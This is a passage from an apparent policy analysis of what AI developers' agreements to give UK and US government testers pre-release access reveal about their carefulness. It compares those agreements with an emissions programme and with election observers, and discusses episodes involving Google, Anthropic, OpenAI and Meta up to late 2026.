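| Early joiners | 62 | Highest | Significantly lower than non-members |
| Late joiners | 21 | Lowest | No significant difference from non-members |
| Non-members | 49 | Between the two | Basis for comparison |

As a group, members did no better than non-members. An earlier evaluation, which covered only 1995 to 1997 and the 50 largest utilities east of the Rocky Mountains, had found the same. Outsiders could therefore infer nothing about a company's emissions from its membership alone, but they could infer something if they knew it had joined at the start.

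It is less clear how much they could learn from it. Delmas and Montes-Sancho estimate the relative fall in emissions at 14.1% for early joiners and 1.6% for all members, but in their worked example an early joiner goes from 0.69 to 0.204 tons per megawatt-hour, a fall of about 70%, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size. They also infer cuts from a model of the level of a company's emissions, so part of the gap may have existed before the programme began. With only 21 late joiners, the estimate for that group is imprecise, and some of them may have made modest cuts that were too small to detect.

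Late joiners had spent less on pollution controls than the companies that never joined, whereas in the worked example the developers that refuse are the careless ones. Staying out of Climate Challenge did companies fairly little harm, although one campaign group put a non-member, Virginia Power, on its list of the worst polluters, partly for failing to join. Companies with reasonable records could therefore stay out, while those with poor records had more to gain from associating themselves with the early joiners. Where refusing does little harm, a late acceptance may be a worse sign than a refusal.

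Timing is also hard to interpret because early joiners differed from the others. They faced more political pressure in their states, spent more on dealing with regulators and were more likely to be among the biggest sellers in their markets. Most had ties to the trade association that helped create the programme. They also had a financial reason to record their cuts, since the Department of Energy had suggested that companies might receive credit for them if emissions limits became law. Some of their better performance may have come from being watched more closely.

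For predicting emissions, the reason may not matter much, as long as the scrutiny lasts. But outsiders want to know whether an AI developer is careful, and a company that behaves well under pressure might stop once the pressure ends. OpenAI and Anthropic, which signed the first agreements with the US center in 2024, may have been more careful than the companies that signed later, or they may just have been better known in Washington and more eager to influence the rules.

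### How far the comparisons carry over to AI

Election observers publish their conclusions, unlike most government testers of AI models. Hyde generally doesn't count foreign delegations that report only to their own governments as observers, partly because they are hard to distinguish from embassy staff doing their normal work. By that standard, a test whose findings go only to the developer and the government wouldn't count as observation.

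Publishing test results would help, but less than publishing election reports does. A critical election report usually describes something the government did. A test for dangerous abilities measures what a model can do, and a careful developer might easily build a model that is very good at breaking into computer systems. Outsiders would also need to know how the developer responded to the result, for example whether it added safeguards or delayed the release.

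A government with something to hide could look for lenient election observers among dozens of organisations. AI developers, by contrast, deal mainly with two government offices, which should make it harder to find a lenient tester, though they can still hire private evaluators and decide which version of a model each tester receives.

Both studies could also compare large groups, and the electricity companies all had emissions figures on the same scale. There are perhaps half a dozen leading Western AI developers and no agreed measure of how careful each has been. If the first two to grant access behaved better than the other four, that could easily be a coincidence. But with so few developers, it is practical to follow each one closely, model by model, which nobody could do with 1,759 elections.

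The two practices also started differently. In Hyde's account, leaders who wanted to prove their honesty acted first, and international organisations were slow to respond. With AI models, the British government made the request publicly, at a summit that the companies' executives attended. There was probably some political reward for agreeing and some penalty for refusing from the first day, so there may never have been a period when only careful developers accepted British tests. The pressure can't have been overwhelming, though, because six months after the summit three developers had reportedly still not provided access.

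## Access to the UK institute, 2023 to early 2026

The UK institute had begun testing models by February 2024, three months after the Bletchley summit, but it was still very small. The technology department had one AI researcher when the institute's chair joined the government in June 2023. By May 2024 the institute had just over 30 technical researchers, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*.

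The Verge's *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models* summarises a Financial Times report that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta were pressing the institute to say how long its tests would take and what would happen if it found a risk. By then the institute had started testing existing models and had access to at least one unreleased model, Google's Gemini Ultra.

### The Politico report

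On 17 April 2024 Greg Clark, the Conservative MP who chaired the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, whether the institute had seen the models that leading developers were about to release. She replied that the institute was testing models both before and after deployment, but that she couldn't discuss which ones because that was "highly commercially sensitive information" (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2024).

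Two days later Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had let the institute test a model before release, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had already released its Claude 3 models in March without the institute testing them first. OpenAI and Meta were about to release their next models, so they still had a little time to give the institute access.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement", and that Anthropic was working with the institute on how to do it. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, told Politico that AI companies couldn't jump through hoops in every jurisdiction, and that Meta's main relationship was with the US center. According to the Center for AI Safety, other sources at the companies worried that testing might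 leak their intellectual property or slow their releases.

Jack Clark's objection was practical, so it should have faded as the institute became better organised. Clegg's was about which government had the right to ask, and nothing the institute did would have answered it. Meta seems to have seen little political reward in pleasing Britain, and the Bletchley statement's emphasis on governments testing models developed in their own countries gave it a partial excuse for not doing so.

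Soon after Politico's report, a commenter in an online discussion wrote that people at the institute, and at either OpenAI or Anthropic, had privately described it as very wrong. According to the commenter, other developers besides Google DeepMind were also sharing models early, but nobody could say more because information about unreleased models was secret. This account is second-hand, and staff at the institute had an interest in its looking successful. But Politico's claim about OpenAI and Meta also relied on unnamed sources, four people it described as close to the matter.

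The institute's progress report, published a month later, could support either version. It mentions tests on "a frontier model before it was deployed", which fits Politico's account of a single willing developer. But the Chancellor had already announced that test in his Budget early in the year, so there could have been others by May. The report also describes "real engagement" from leading companies on pre-deployment testing, which could mean anything from a full test to a few meetings. Politico's account of Claude 3 is probably the most reliable part, since Jack Clark's explanation would make little sense if Anthropic had shared the models before releasing them.

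### The MPs' request and the count of 16

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee took up the report in May 2024. In *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), MPs asked the government to list the models the institute had tested before deployment, summarise the findings, and say whether any developer had declined to make changes the institute wanted. They also asked which models the institute had failed to get and why, and wanted the government to name any developer that had refused access and publish the developer's justification.

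The government didn't do so at the time. A general election was weeks away, and according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*, the department did not respond when asked whether the institute had tested every model that the companies had promised. The new Labour government replied to the committee in January 2025. According to *Governance of AI*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin, ministers promised to give the institute a statutory footing and said that work on securing access agreements with developers was continuing. More than a year after the Bletchley summit, the government was still negotiating access that some people believed the companies had agreed to there.

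Naming refusers would have discouraged developers from refusing, so more of the careless ones would probably have agreed to tests, and outsiders would have learned less from each agreement. The MPs would presumably have accepted this because they wanted the tests to happen. Naming would also need some care, because a developer hasn't refused anything if the institute never asked to test its models or had no time to test a model it offered.

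*Our First Year*, by the institute's director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, reported in November 2024 that the institute had evaluated 16 models in total and had worked with companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Hersey (2024), in *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*, reported that officials said these companies had come forward because the institute was "world leading". If that is right, some developers may have wanted the testers' findings for their own sake, a motive that would attract careful developers more than careless ones.

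The total doesn't distinguish tests before release from tests of publicly available models. By April 2024 the institute had tested five public models, which it identified only by colour in its published results. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) noted that outsiders didn't know the models' names or whether the institute had used the latest versions. If the 16 include those five, at most 11 were tests of unreleased models. Ilott and Leung say that the institute regularly evaluates public models, so the real figure may be much lower.

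Better evidence came on 19 November 2024, when the AI Security Institute published a pre-deployment evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and on 18 December, when it published one of OpenAI's o1. It carried out both with the US center. Whether or not Politico was right in April, two of the three developers it had listed as holding back were giving access by December. Jack Clark's explanation therefore looks more plausible now than it probably did at the time. Meta isn't among the companies the institute named, but the institute never claimed to name them all.

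### Gemini 2.5 Pro

According to Politico, Google was the first developer to give the institute access to its models in 2024, and it had shared earlier generations of Gemini. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it said beat its rivals on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins". Google released the model without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and the tests run on it.

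On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that there was no safety report because the release was "experimental". She said Google had already run safety tests and would publish the results at the production launch, after a limited release to collect feedback and improve the model. But a few days earlier Google had given the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users and posted that it wanted to get the model into more people's hands "asap".

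When Fortune (2025) asked that April whether the UK institute or the US center had tested the model, Google's statement didn't address the question. The first model card came out 22 days after the release and had only a brief section on safety. A longer version followed on 28 April and reported significant, though not yet dangerous, improvements in areas such as hacking. It mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them. A Google spokesperson told Fortune that any suggestion that the company had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate".

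The matter might have ended there if PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, hadn't organised an open letter. It published the letter on 29 August 2025 with the signatures of 60 British parliamentarians, among them the former defence secretary Des Browne. They accused Google DeepMind of a "troubling breach of trust". According to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, they wanted three things from Google:

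- a definition of deployment as the moment when a model becomes publicly accessible;
- a fixed timetable for publishing safety evaluations of future models;
- the names of the government agencies and other outsiders that tested each model, with the exact dates.

Google replied that its models went through rigorous checks, some of them by the UK institute and other outside testers, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". It also told TIME, which had the letter before publication, that it had shared the model with the institute only after the release on 25 March. Both statements can be true, but someone who read only the first would probably conclude that the institute had tested the model before its release. The timing was established five months after the release, following an unanswered press inquiry and a protest by 60 parliamentarians.

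The signatories had a stronger case on disclosure than on access. The Seoul commitments didn't require government tests, but under them Google was expected to publish information about its models' risks and explain how outsiders, if any, took part in assessing them. A model card that refers to unnamed external testers does this badly, if at all. The signatories were writing about late and thin reporting, and their letter was the only reason it became known that the institute had missed the release.

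### When a model counts as deployed

Google's defence in April relied on distinguishing an experimental release from a real one. The letter's signatories objected that calling a publicly accessible model experimental didn't free Google from its safety obligations. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, compared Google to a carmaker that sold a vehicle and asked the public to report back when the brakes failed.

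The stages matter because whether a test counts as "pre-deployment" depends on when deployment happens. Gemini 2.5 Pro went through at least three. Google released it as "experimental" on 25 March. By 9 May it was a "preview", and Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) said that a detailed technical report would follow once the whole 2.5 series was "generally available". A longer report appeared in late June. Under the letter's definition, the March release was deployment, so the institute tested the model too late. If deployment means general availability, the institute might have tested the model weeks before deployment, although millions of people were already using it. Google doesn't seem to have used that second definition to defend the timing of the institute's test, but its reason for delaying the safety report would support doing so.

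Other developers have disputed different terms. In 2025 OpenAI decided not to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying that it was "not a frontier model" because the company's reasoning models did better on many benchmarks. That may well have been true, and requiring a government test of every minor update would waste time. But OpenAI was judging its own product, as would any developer that decided its own release was experimental.

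The parliamentarians' definition would remove most of this freedom, since anybody can see when a model becomes available to the public. A developer could still give a model to a large group of selected customers for months without releasing it publicly, or keep changing it after the institute had finished testing, so that testers and customers never used quite the same version. Even so, a crude date that applies to all developers is more useful for comparing them than a subtler one that each company sets for itself.

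### How much one missed test reveals

The Gemini 2.5 Pro episode has several possible explanations. Critics could read it as evidence that Google had become careless or always had been, but not all of the other explanations excuse the company either.

Having its headquarters in London probably helped Google DeepMind to be first in 2024. It dealt more with the British government than its American rivals did, and had more to lose by annoying the government. Its early cooperation is therefore weaker evidence of carefulness. Similarly, the electricity companies that joined Climate Challenge first had closer ties to its organisers. But Google DeepMind was still in London in March 2025, so location can't explain why the institute missed the release.

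Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI's British branch, told TIME that the campaign had picked Google because it was nearby, and that he was worried about other companies too. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and published the safety report 22 days later, the same delay as Google's. xAI released Grok 4 in July and still hadn't published a safety report by the end of August. These lapses in publishing don't show which developers gave the institute early access, but they suggest that the amount of criticism a company gets is a poor guide to how its conduct compares with others'.

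The institute's limited capacity could explain some of the gaps in early 2024, when it had few staff and developers couldn't find out how long a test would take. That explanation is less plausible a year later, since Ilott and Leung wrote in November 2024 that the institute could run several testing exercises at once.

The institute's choice of models probably doesn't explain the delay either. The Commons committee quotes the institute's policy, which was to select models by how accessible they would be and by the estimated risk that they had harmful capabilities, judged partly by the computing power used to train them. Gemini 2.5 Pro was Google's most capable model, and it was free. The institute eventually tested it, so it was evidently interested. If the institute had turned down an earlier offer, Google could have told its critics so, and there is no sign that it did.

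Politics had also changed. During the 2024 election campaign Peter Kyle, later the technology secretary, had said that he would "require" leading developers to share their safety tests. By February 2025, a month before the release, the government had reportedly delayed its plans for AI legislation to fit in better with the Trump administration. A developer might reasonably have thought that disappointing the institute now carried less risk. That would lower the net political reward, K, although nobody has shown that it influenced Google.

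The remaining explanation is pressure to release the model, which Google's own "asap" most readily suggests. Unlike the others, it doesn't count in the company's favour. The main drawback of a test for a developer is the delay, so one that gives early access only when it isn't in a hurry is behaving as a careless developer would.

Google released its next major model, Gemini 3, in late 2025. A parliamentary question in January 2026 rested on the assumption that Google DeepMind had shared it with the institute before release, and the minister who replied didn't correct this. Google may have decided that the earlier omission was a mistake, or the letter may have made another omission too embarrassing. In the second case, a careless company would have shared the model too.

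The table shows the releases up to early 2026 for which there is a reasonably clear public account.

| Model | Developer | Did the UK institute have it before release? | How outsiders found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | Google | Yes | Press reports |
| Claude 3 | Anthropic | No | Politico, with a comment from Anthropic |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Anthropic | Yes | The institute published its evaluation |
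| o1 | OpenAI | Yes | The institute published its evaluation |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | No | Google told TIME five months later |
| Gemini 3 | Google | Yes | A parliamentary question took it as given |

A rough calculation shows how much outsiders can learn from such a record. Suppose, again with arbitrary numbers, that a careful developer gives the institute early access to 80% of its models and a careless one to 50%, and that outsiders start with a 50% belief that a particular developer is careful. One missed test should lower that belief to about 29%, while one successful test should instead raise it to about 62%. Google's record of access, no access and access brings it to 51%, almost where it began.

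Longer records would be much more informative. With ten releases, a developer that gave early access to eight would have an 87% chance of being careful, and one that gave early access to five would have a 10% chance. But the calculation treats each missed test as an independent choice by the developer. A missed test should hardly count if the institute was too busy, or if a government had asked the company to hold the model back, as the White House reportedly did in 2026, so outsiders need to know why each test was missed.

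### What outsiders can check

In January 2026, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, was asked in Parliament whether the institute had received access equivalent to Google's for the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before their public release. He answered that the government "does not give a running commentary" on the models it tests or has access to, because of commercial and security sensitivities (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In March he gave almost the same answer to a question about the institute's assessment of xAI's Grok, without confirming that an assessment existed (Parallel Parliament, *Grok*, 2026).

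There are decent reasons for some secrecy. Confirming that a model is under test would reveal an upcoming launch, and detailed results could help an attacker. Neither reason fits the January question very well, because it asked about models that the companies had already released, and a yes or no would have disclosed no findings. The government may instead be afraid of losing the developers' goodwill, which it depends on. A company that looked bad in a published comparison might be less willing to hand over its next model.

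Ministers are more forthcoming in general terms. By October 2025 the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models, and the government has named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among their developers, without saying which models the institute had seen early. The institute acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had so far shared its results mainly within government and with the companies. According to Westminster Brief, a minister told MPs in May 2026 that the institute had engaged with "all the frontier companies" before they deployed their models. This would be close to complete pooling if engagement meant a full test, but if it meant a conversation, there could still be large differences between the companies. Outsiders cannot find out which it was.

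MPs don't have much better access than the public. In September 2026, the chair of the Commons business committee wrote to the institute's director to ask for an urgent meeting. The committee complained that its first request, made in July, had gone unconfirmed for almost two months (House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, 2026).

The information that becomes public isn't a random sample either. Narayan wouldn't discuss four developers in January 2026, but confirmed in October that the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Companies like to mention tests they have gone through, and governments like to mention access they have won, but neither has much reason to announce that a test didn't happen.

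This makes silence hard to interpret. Suppose, with the same figures as before, that half of all early tests become public and missed tests never do. Outsiders would then hear nothing about 60% of a careful developer's models and 75% of a careless one's. If they hear nothing about a new model, their estimate of the probability that its developer is careful should fall from 50% to about 44%. If they knew the test had been missed, it would fall to 29%.

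## The US testing agreements, 2024 to 2026

The US center announces its agreements with developers, whereas British ministers seldom confirm which models the UK institute has tested. Outsiders can therefore compare the companies by when they signed with the US center. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. Meta, the other large American developer, doesn't seem to have signed by early December 2026.

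### What the companies agreed to

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the center's parent agency, announced the first agreements on 29 August 2024 in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. OpenAI and Anthropic had each signed a memorandum of understanding that would give the center access to major new models before and after their public release. The companies would also work with the center on ways to measure and reduce risks. Elizabeth Kelly, the center's director at the time, called the agreements "just the start". The center planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, in close collaboration with the UK institute.

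No other developer signed an agreement for 20 months. Then, on 5 May 2026, the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The center had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect instructions from Commerce Secretary Lutnick and the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan.

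| | August 2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI; OpenAI and Anthropic on new terms |
| Stated purpose | Safety research and testing | National security testing, product improvements, tracking international competition |
| When the center sees models | Before and after release | Before and after release |
| Versions it receives | Not mentioned | Often models with reduced or no safeguards |
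| Others involved | UK institute | Evaluators from across the US government |
| Classified testing | Not mentioned | Possible |

Neither announcement mentions a minimum number of days for testing, a right to publish the findings or a penalty for holding a model back. Going by the announcements alone, a company could keep its agreement by handing over a model the day before launch. NIST says developers "frequently" supply models with reduced safeguards, which implies that they sometimes don't. It doesn't say which developers supply them or how often, though that would help tell developers apart.

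By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. That is about two a month if it began with the first agreements. NIST didn't say whose models it tested or how many of the tests took place before release, so most could have been on models that were already public.

### Why three companies signed later

The 20-month gap might suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic were more careful. If signing brought little political reward in 2024, careless developers would have had no reason to sign, and the three that signed in 2026 would include companies that had waited until the reward grew. The same thing happens in the worked example as K, the net political reward, rises from below 1 to 3 or more.

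K probably did change in that time, though it may have fallen before it rose. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). The center had started under that order, and The New York Times reported that the new administration had sidelined it, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release*. A developer that signed in 2025 would mostly have pleased an office that the administration didn't value much.

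In spring 2026 Anthropic had a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, with advanced hacking abilities. Officials worried about the misuse of such models, but the White House also wanted to use Mythos and was looking for a way around its own ban on federal agencies buying from Anthropic. On 4 May, news outlets reported that the administration was considering government reviews of new models before release. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* pointed out that Trump's officials had mocked this idea when it was Biden's. The center announced the three new agreements the next day, 5 May.

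One day is too short for news reports to have produced three agreements. Private conversations are a more likely cause. Bloomberg Government's *White House Weighs AI Working Group, Model Testing, NYT Reports* (2026) reports that officials had told executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about some of the plans the week before, but it doesn't mention Microsoft or xAI. Most likely the negotiations were already under way and the prospect of compulsory reviews helped to finish them. The electricity companies in Climate Challenge had a similar motive.

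The center announced all three agreements on the same day, which also suggests a common cause, because three companies are unlikely to have become more careful at the same time. But the center may have held the agreements so it could announce them together.

Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said that rigorous testing was "essential to building trust and confidence" in AI, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. A careless company could say this too, and Microsoft's announcement of a similar agreement with the UK institute may be better evidence of its motives, since it didn't need one to please the Trump administration.

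### Who asked whom, and when

Signing late is evidence against a developer only if the developer could have signed earlier. NIST didn't explain in its announcements how the center chose which companies to approach, or whether it approached Google, Microsoft and xAI in 2024. A small, new office might sensibly have started with two developers.

Whom the center asked to sign in 2024 can make a large difference to what outsiders should infer from a late signature. Suppose that half of developers are careful and that everyone had signed by 2026. Suppose also that a careful developer would have signed in 2024 with a probability of 90% if asked, and a careless one with a probability of 30%. If the center asked every developer in 2024, one that signed only in 2026 has a 12.5% chance of being careful. If the center asked a random half of them, the chance is about 39%. If outsiders knew that the center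 had never asked a particular developer, its late signature should not change their estimate from 50%. An early signer has a 75% chance of being careful in both of the first two cases.

The order in which developers gave access in the UK is another reason for caution. Google DeepMind seems to have given access before Anthropic there, whereas in the US Anthropic was among the first to sign and Google was among the last. If carefulness alone decided the order, it should have been roughly the same in both countries. Location, contacts and the government's priorities must explain some of the difference.

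The 2024 and 2026 agreements also differed somewhat in what they asked of companies. In 2024 the center asked for help with safety research, and its British counterpart was a partner. By 2026 it was offering national security tests, and the administration had dropped the word "safety" from the center's name. A company might reasonably like only one of these arrangements, and only OpenAI and Anthropic have accepted both.

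Accepting the second was awkward for Anthropic. In March 2026 the Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk because it wouldn't loosen its restrictions on autonomous weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Two lawsuits were still open when the center announced the new terms. Anthropic may have kept giving access because it valued the tests, whatever it thought of the government, but a company the government has blacklisted also has an unusually strong reason to help another part of it.

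### Sharing models without an agreement

The center may have seen companies' models before the companies signed agreements. Two government officials told Mickle, Tan and Frenkel, for the June 2026 New York Times story *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise*, that the companies had been submitting models "for several months as a goodwill gesture", though the story quotes no documents on this point. Several months before late June is earlier than 5 May. Engadget's *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models* interpreted the officials' account to mean that all the companies except Meta had been sharing models voluntarily.

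If so, at least one of Google, Microsoft and xAI gave the government models before signing anything. But the officials didn't say which companies they meant, and their statement could be roughly true even if they meant only OpenAI and Anthropic. Fox Business said the May agreements built on earlier partnerships with the three new signatories. It appears to have misread NIST's announcement, because MeriTalk identified the earlier partnerships as those with OpenAI and Anthropic.

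The real gap was probably shorter than 20 months for some of the later companies, perhaps by a few months. Nobody seems to have reported that any of them shared unreleased models with the center in 2024 or 2025.

Sharing a model quietly as a "goodwill gesture" can't improve a company's reputation with the public, but it can please the officials who receive it. In the worked example's terms, the companies may have earned the political reward without the reputational one. They may also have wanted the test results. The public then learned from the signed agreements about something officials already knew.

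### Meta stays outside

Meta was the exception. On 23 June 2026, Mickle and colleagues reported that the administration had been pressing it by email to submit its models for voluntary review. Their sources were four people familiar with the request, which was confidential. According to these people, Meta was the only major American developer without an agreement. ("Major" leaves out Amazon and Nvidia, which also build models and signed the Seoul commitments.)

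Meta's policy team was negotiating with the Commerce Department, and it wasn't clear whether they would reach an agreement. Francis Brennan, a Meta spokesperson, said that the company still had details to settle but hoped to sign soon. The Commerce Department's spokesperson, Ben Kass, said that the center regularly discussed voluntary agreements with companies and that the story was "not unusual".

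Meta had delayed an agreement but not refused one, and had given no reason beyond unspecified details. The delay is odd because Clegg had told Politico in 2024 that Meta dealt mainly with the US center. Two years later, all of Meta's main American rivals had agreements with the center, but Meta didn't.

Meta's next release made the missing agreement more important. On 9 July, 16 days after Brennan's statement, Meta published its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026). Muse Spark 1.1 was an improved version of Meta's leading model, which the company was now also offering to outside developers. Meta found that without safeguards the model reached the company's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons, and it could not rule out the same for cyberattacks. It concluded that its safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower", and released the model.

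The US center exists to check judgements like this one. The report's summary mentions independent outside assessments but no government test. For its own tests, Meta had already built a version of the model without refusal training, similar to the reduced-safeguard models that other developers gave the center. Giving the center this version would presumably have taken little extra work, though Meta might have worried about sharing it outside the company.

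A more charitable reading is that Meta thought the government had more urgent models to look at. The administration's main concern by then was hacking, where Muse Spark 1.1 was well behind its competitors. It scored 0.8 on ExploitGym, a test of cyber ability, against 14.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and 0.5 against 26 on another, CyScenarioBench. That argument is weaker for biology, where Meta's and OpenAI's models were about level on several tests.

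### The price of staying out

Meta's case is the best available evidence of the consequences an American developer faces for not agreeing to testing. The argument that political pressure has made access uninformative holds only if those consequences are serious. For Meta, they appear to have been minor so far.

Meta got some bad publicity for not having an agreement. *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the company as "conspicuously outside" an arrangement its peers had accepted, and others, including Engadget and Quartz (2026), covered the story. But they were all repeating a single New York Times report, and the attention didn't last. In August, CNA's *Meta, Anthropic invited to meet with Trump officials about AI safety testing* reported that Meta was going to the White House to discuss the government's new tests, but didn't mention that Meta had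 no agreement with the center.

The invitation suggests that the administration wasn't punishing the company, and relations looked better still in September. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, circulated a draft of what became the White House accord on AI, according to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026), which summarised Gold's *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (2026). On 3 December Meta and the other signatories met officials to discuss carrying out the accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord is separate from the testing agreements, and neither Meta nor the center seems to have announced the testing agreement that Brennan hoped for in June. The company could still be sharing models informally, as others had done.

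Anthropic did give officials access to its new model, Fable 5, for review, but it fared worse that summer. In mid-June the government gave it less than 90 minutes to suspend foreigners' access to Fable 5 and a related model, and Anthropic blocked all users to be sure of complying. According to two people who spoke to Mickle and colleagues, the problem came from a paper by Amazon researchers, who had found a weakness that hackers could exploit. Relations soon improved, but Anthropic's cooperation had not protected it from the order, which would not have encouraged anyone at Meta who was considering the agreement that week.

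Meta's experience is weak evidence about the other developers. Zuckerberg could take his case to the president and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, whom he sat beside at a state dinner. Egypt was in a similar position when it turned away election observers. A developer with fewer friends in Washington might have faced worse consequences for the same delay. Meta also said publicly that it meant to sign, and an outright refusal might have drawn a harsher response. The five developers that signed had to decide without knowing how the government would treat Meta.

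Still, if developers can refuse with little consequence, near-universal acceptance needs a different explanation. Most of these companies may be careful, in which case their signatures are informative after all. But the agreements may also be too easy to be worth refusing, as in the worked example when a test is only a small burden for careless developers. The published terms suggest the second explanation, since they include no minimum testing time and no power to delay a release. If so, outsiders would learn more from agreements with stricter requirements, whatever the political pressure.

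Meta's absence is harder to explain if the agreement places little burden on a company, because a careful developer would seem to have little reason to spend six months or more on the details. But if the US government hardly minds the delay, Meta had no particular reason to hurry, and bureaucratic slowness might explain much of it. The absence should probably lower an outsider's opinion of Meta's carefulness somewhat, but much less than a flat refusal under heavy pressure would.

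### Models that governments can test without asking

Government testers don't need an agreement with the developer to test an "open-weight" model. The developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download and run it. Several Chinese developers do this, including DeepSeek. Testers can study DeepSeek's models on their own computers for as long as they like, and because they have the weights, they can also train the models to stop refusing requests.

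A test of a DeepSeek model therefore doesn't show whether DeepSeek is willing to have its models tested. The same applies to American open-weight models. Some of the center's 40 evaluations may well have been of this kind, especially since NIST says the government wants to understand the state of international competition, among other things. This is another reason not to treat the total as a measure of developers' cooperation.

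A developer's consent to testing still matters before release. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't take them back, so a flaw that testers find a week after launch will stay in those copies. Early access is therefore arguably more valuable to the public for an open-weight model than for one that runs only on the developer's own servers, which the developer can still fix or withdraw. An open-weight developer that gave a government early access would be giving up something, and outsiders could give it some credit for that. But it shouldn't get credit for tests done after release, which it could not have prevented.

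Meta published the weights of its earlier Llama models, so the US center could examine those without an agreement. But it offers Muse Spark 1.1 through its own products and a paid service for developers, and its report describes measures to prevent theft of the weights. Officials can use the public version like any other customer, but they need Meta's cooperation to see the model before launch or without its safeguards.

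### The order of 2 June and the tests nobody has published

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order on the reviews that officials had been discussing in May. The White House had invited AI executives to a signing ceremony in late May, then abruptly postponed it, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). The final order was nearly identical to the shelved draft. PBS News' *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) attributed the delay to Trump's concern that such a policy could weaken America's technological lead.

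The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to design a classified set of benchmarks and a voluntary process for developers, according to Mondaq's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The benchmarks would measure a model's hacking abilities, with a threshold above which it would count as a "covered frontier model". Through the voluntary process, developers could find out whether their model was covered and, if so, give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with "trusted partners", selected organisations that would get it ahead of the public. Several news reports wrongly described this as 30 days before public release, so the government could see a model earlier than they suggested.

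The order also ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models (quoted in Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*). Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026) nevertheless advised developers that participation "may become an industry norm".

A White House official announced on 3 August that the framework was ready. The White House didn't say what the tests would measure, how it would report the results or whether it would publish any of them, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet Trump officials about AI safety testing* (2026).

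The order made it harder in some ways for outsiders to compare developers. Because the threshold is classified, they cannot tell whether a developer that skipped a review was avoiding one or had a model below the threshold. "Up to 30 days" also sets a maximum but no minimum. A developer that offers 30 days is doing much more than one that offers two, but the public may never learn how many each gave.

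It is also unclear whether a company with an agreement with the center is taking part in the new process. The order gave the design work to other agencies, and in June a person involved told Mickle and colleagues that nobody knew who would lead the reviews. In August, OpenAI publicly asked the administration to give the Commerce Department's AI specialists the central role in any testing. It may have thought them the most competent testers, but it had also worked with them for two years, and a developer would naturally prefer testers whose habits it knew.

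### A bill that would make access compulsory

Some members of Congress want to go much further. On 10 November 2026 Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act. According to MeriTalk, the bill would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before their first release and after any substantial modification, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, which it could extend by another 30, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

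A developer could generally release the model only after following the NSA's recommendations. Gottheimer argued that private testing organisations, which could also do some of the work, lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government.

The bill's chances are hard to judge. The House referred it to two committees, and its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it because the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Even as a proposal, it could change how developers behave. The more likely a compulsory law seems, the more a developer gains by pointing to a voluntary arrangement that works, so careless developers would join such arrangements along with careful ones.

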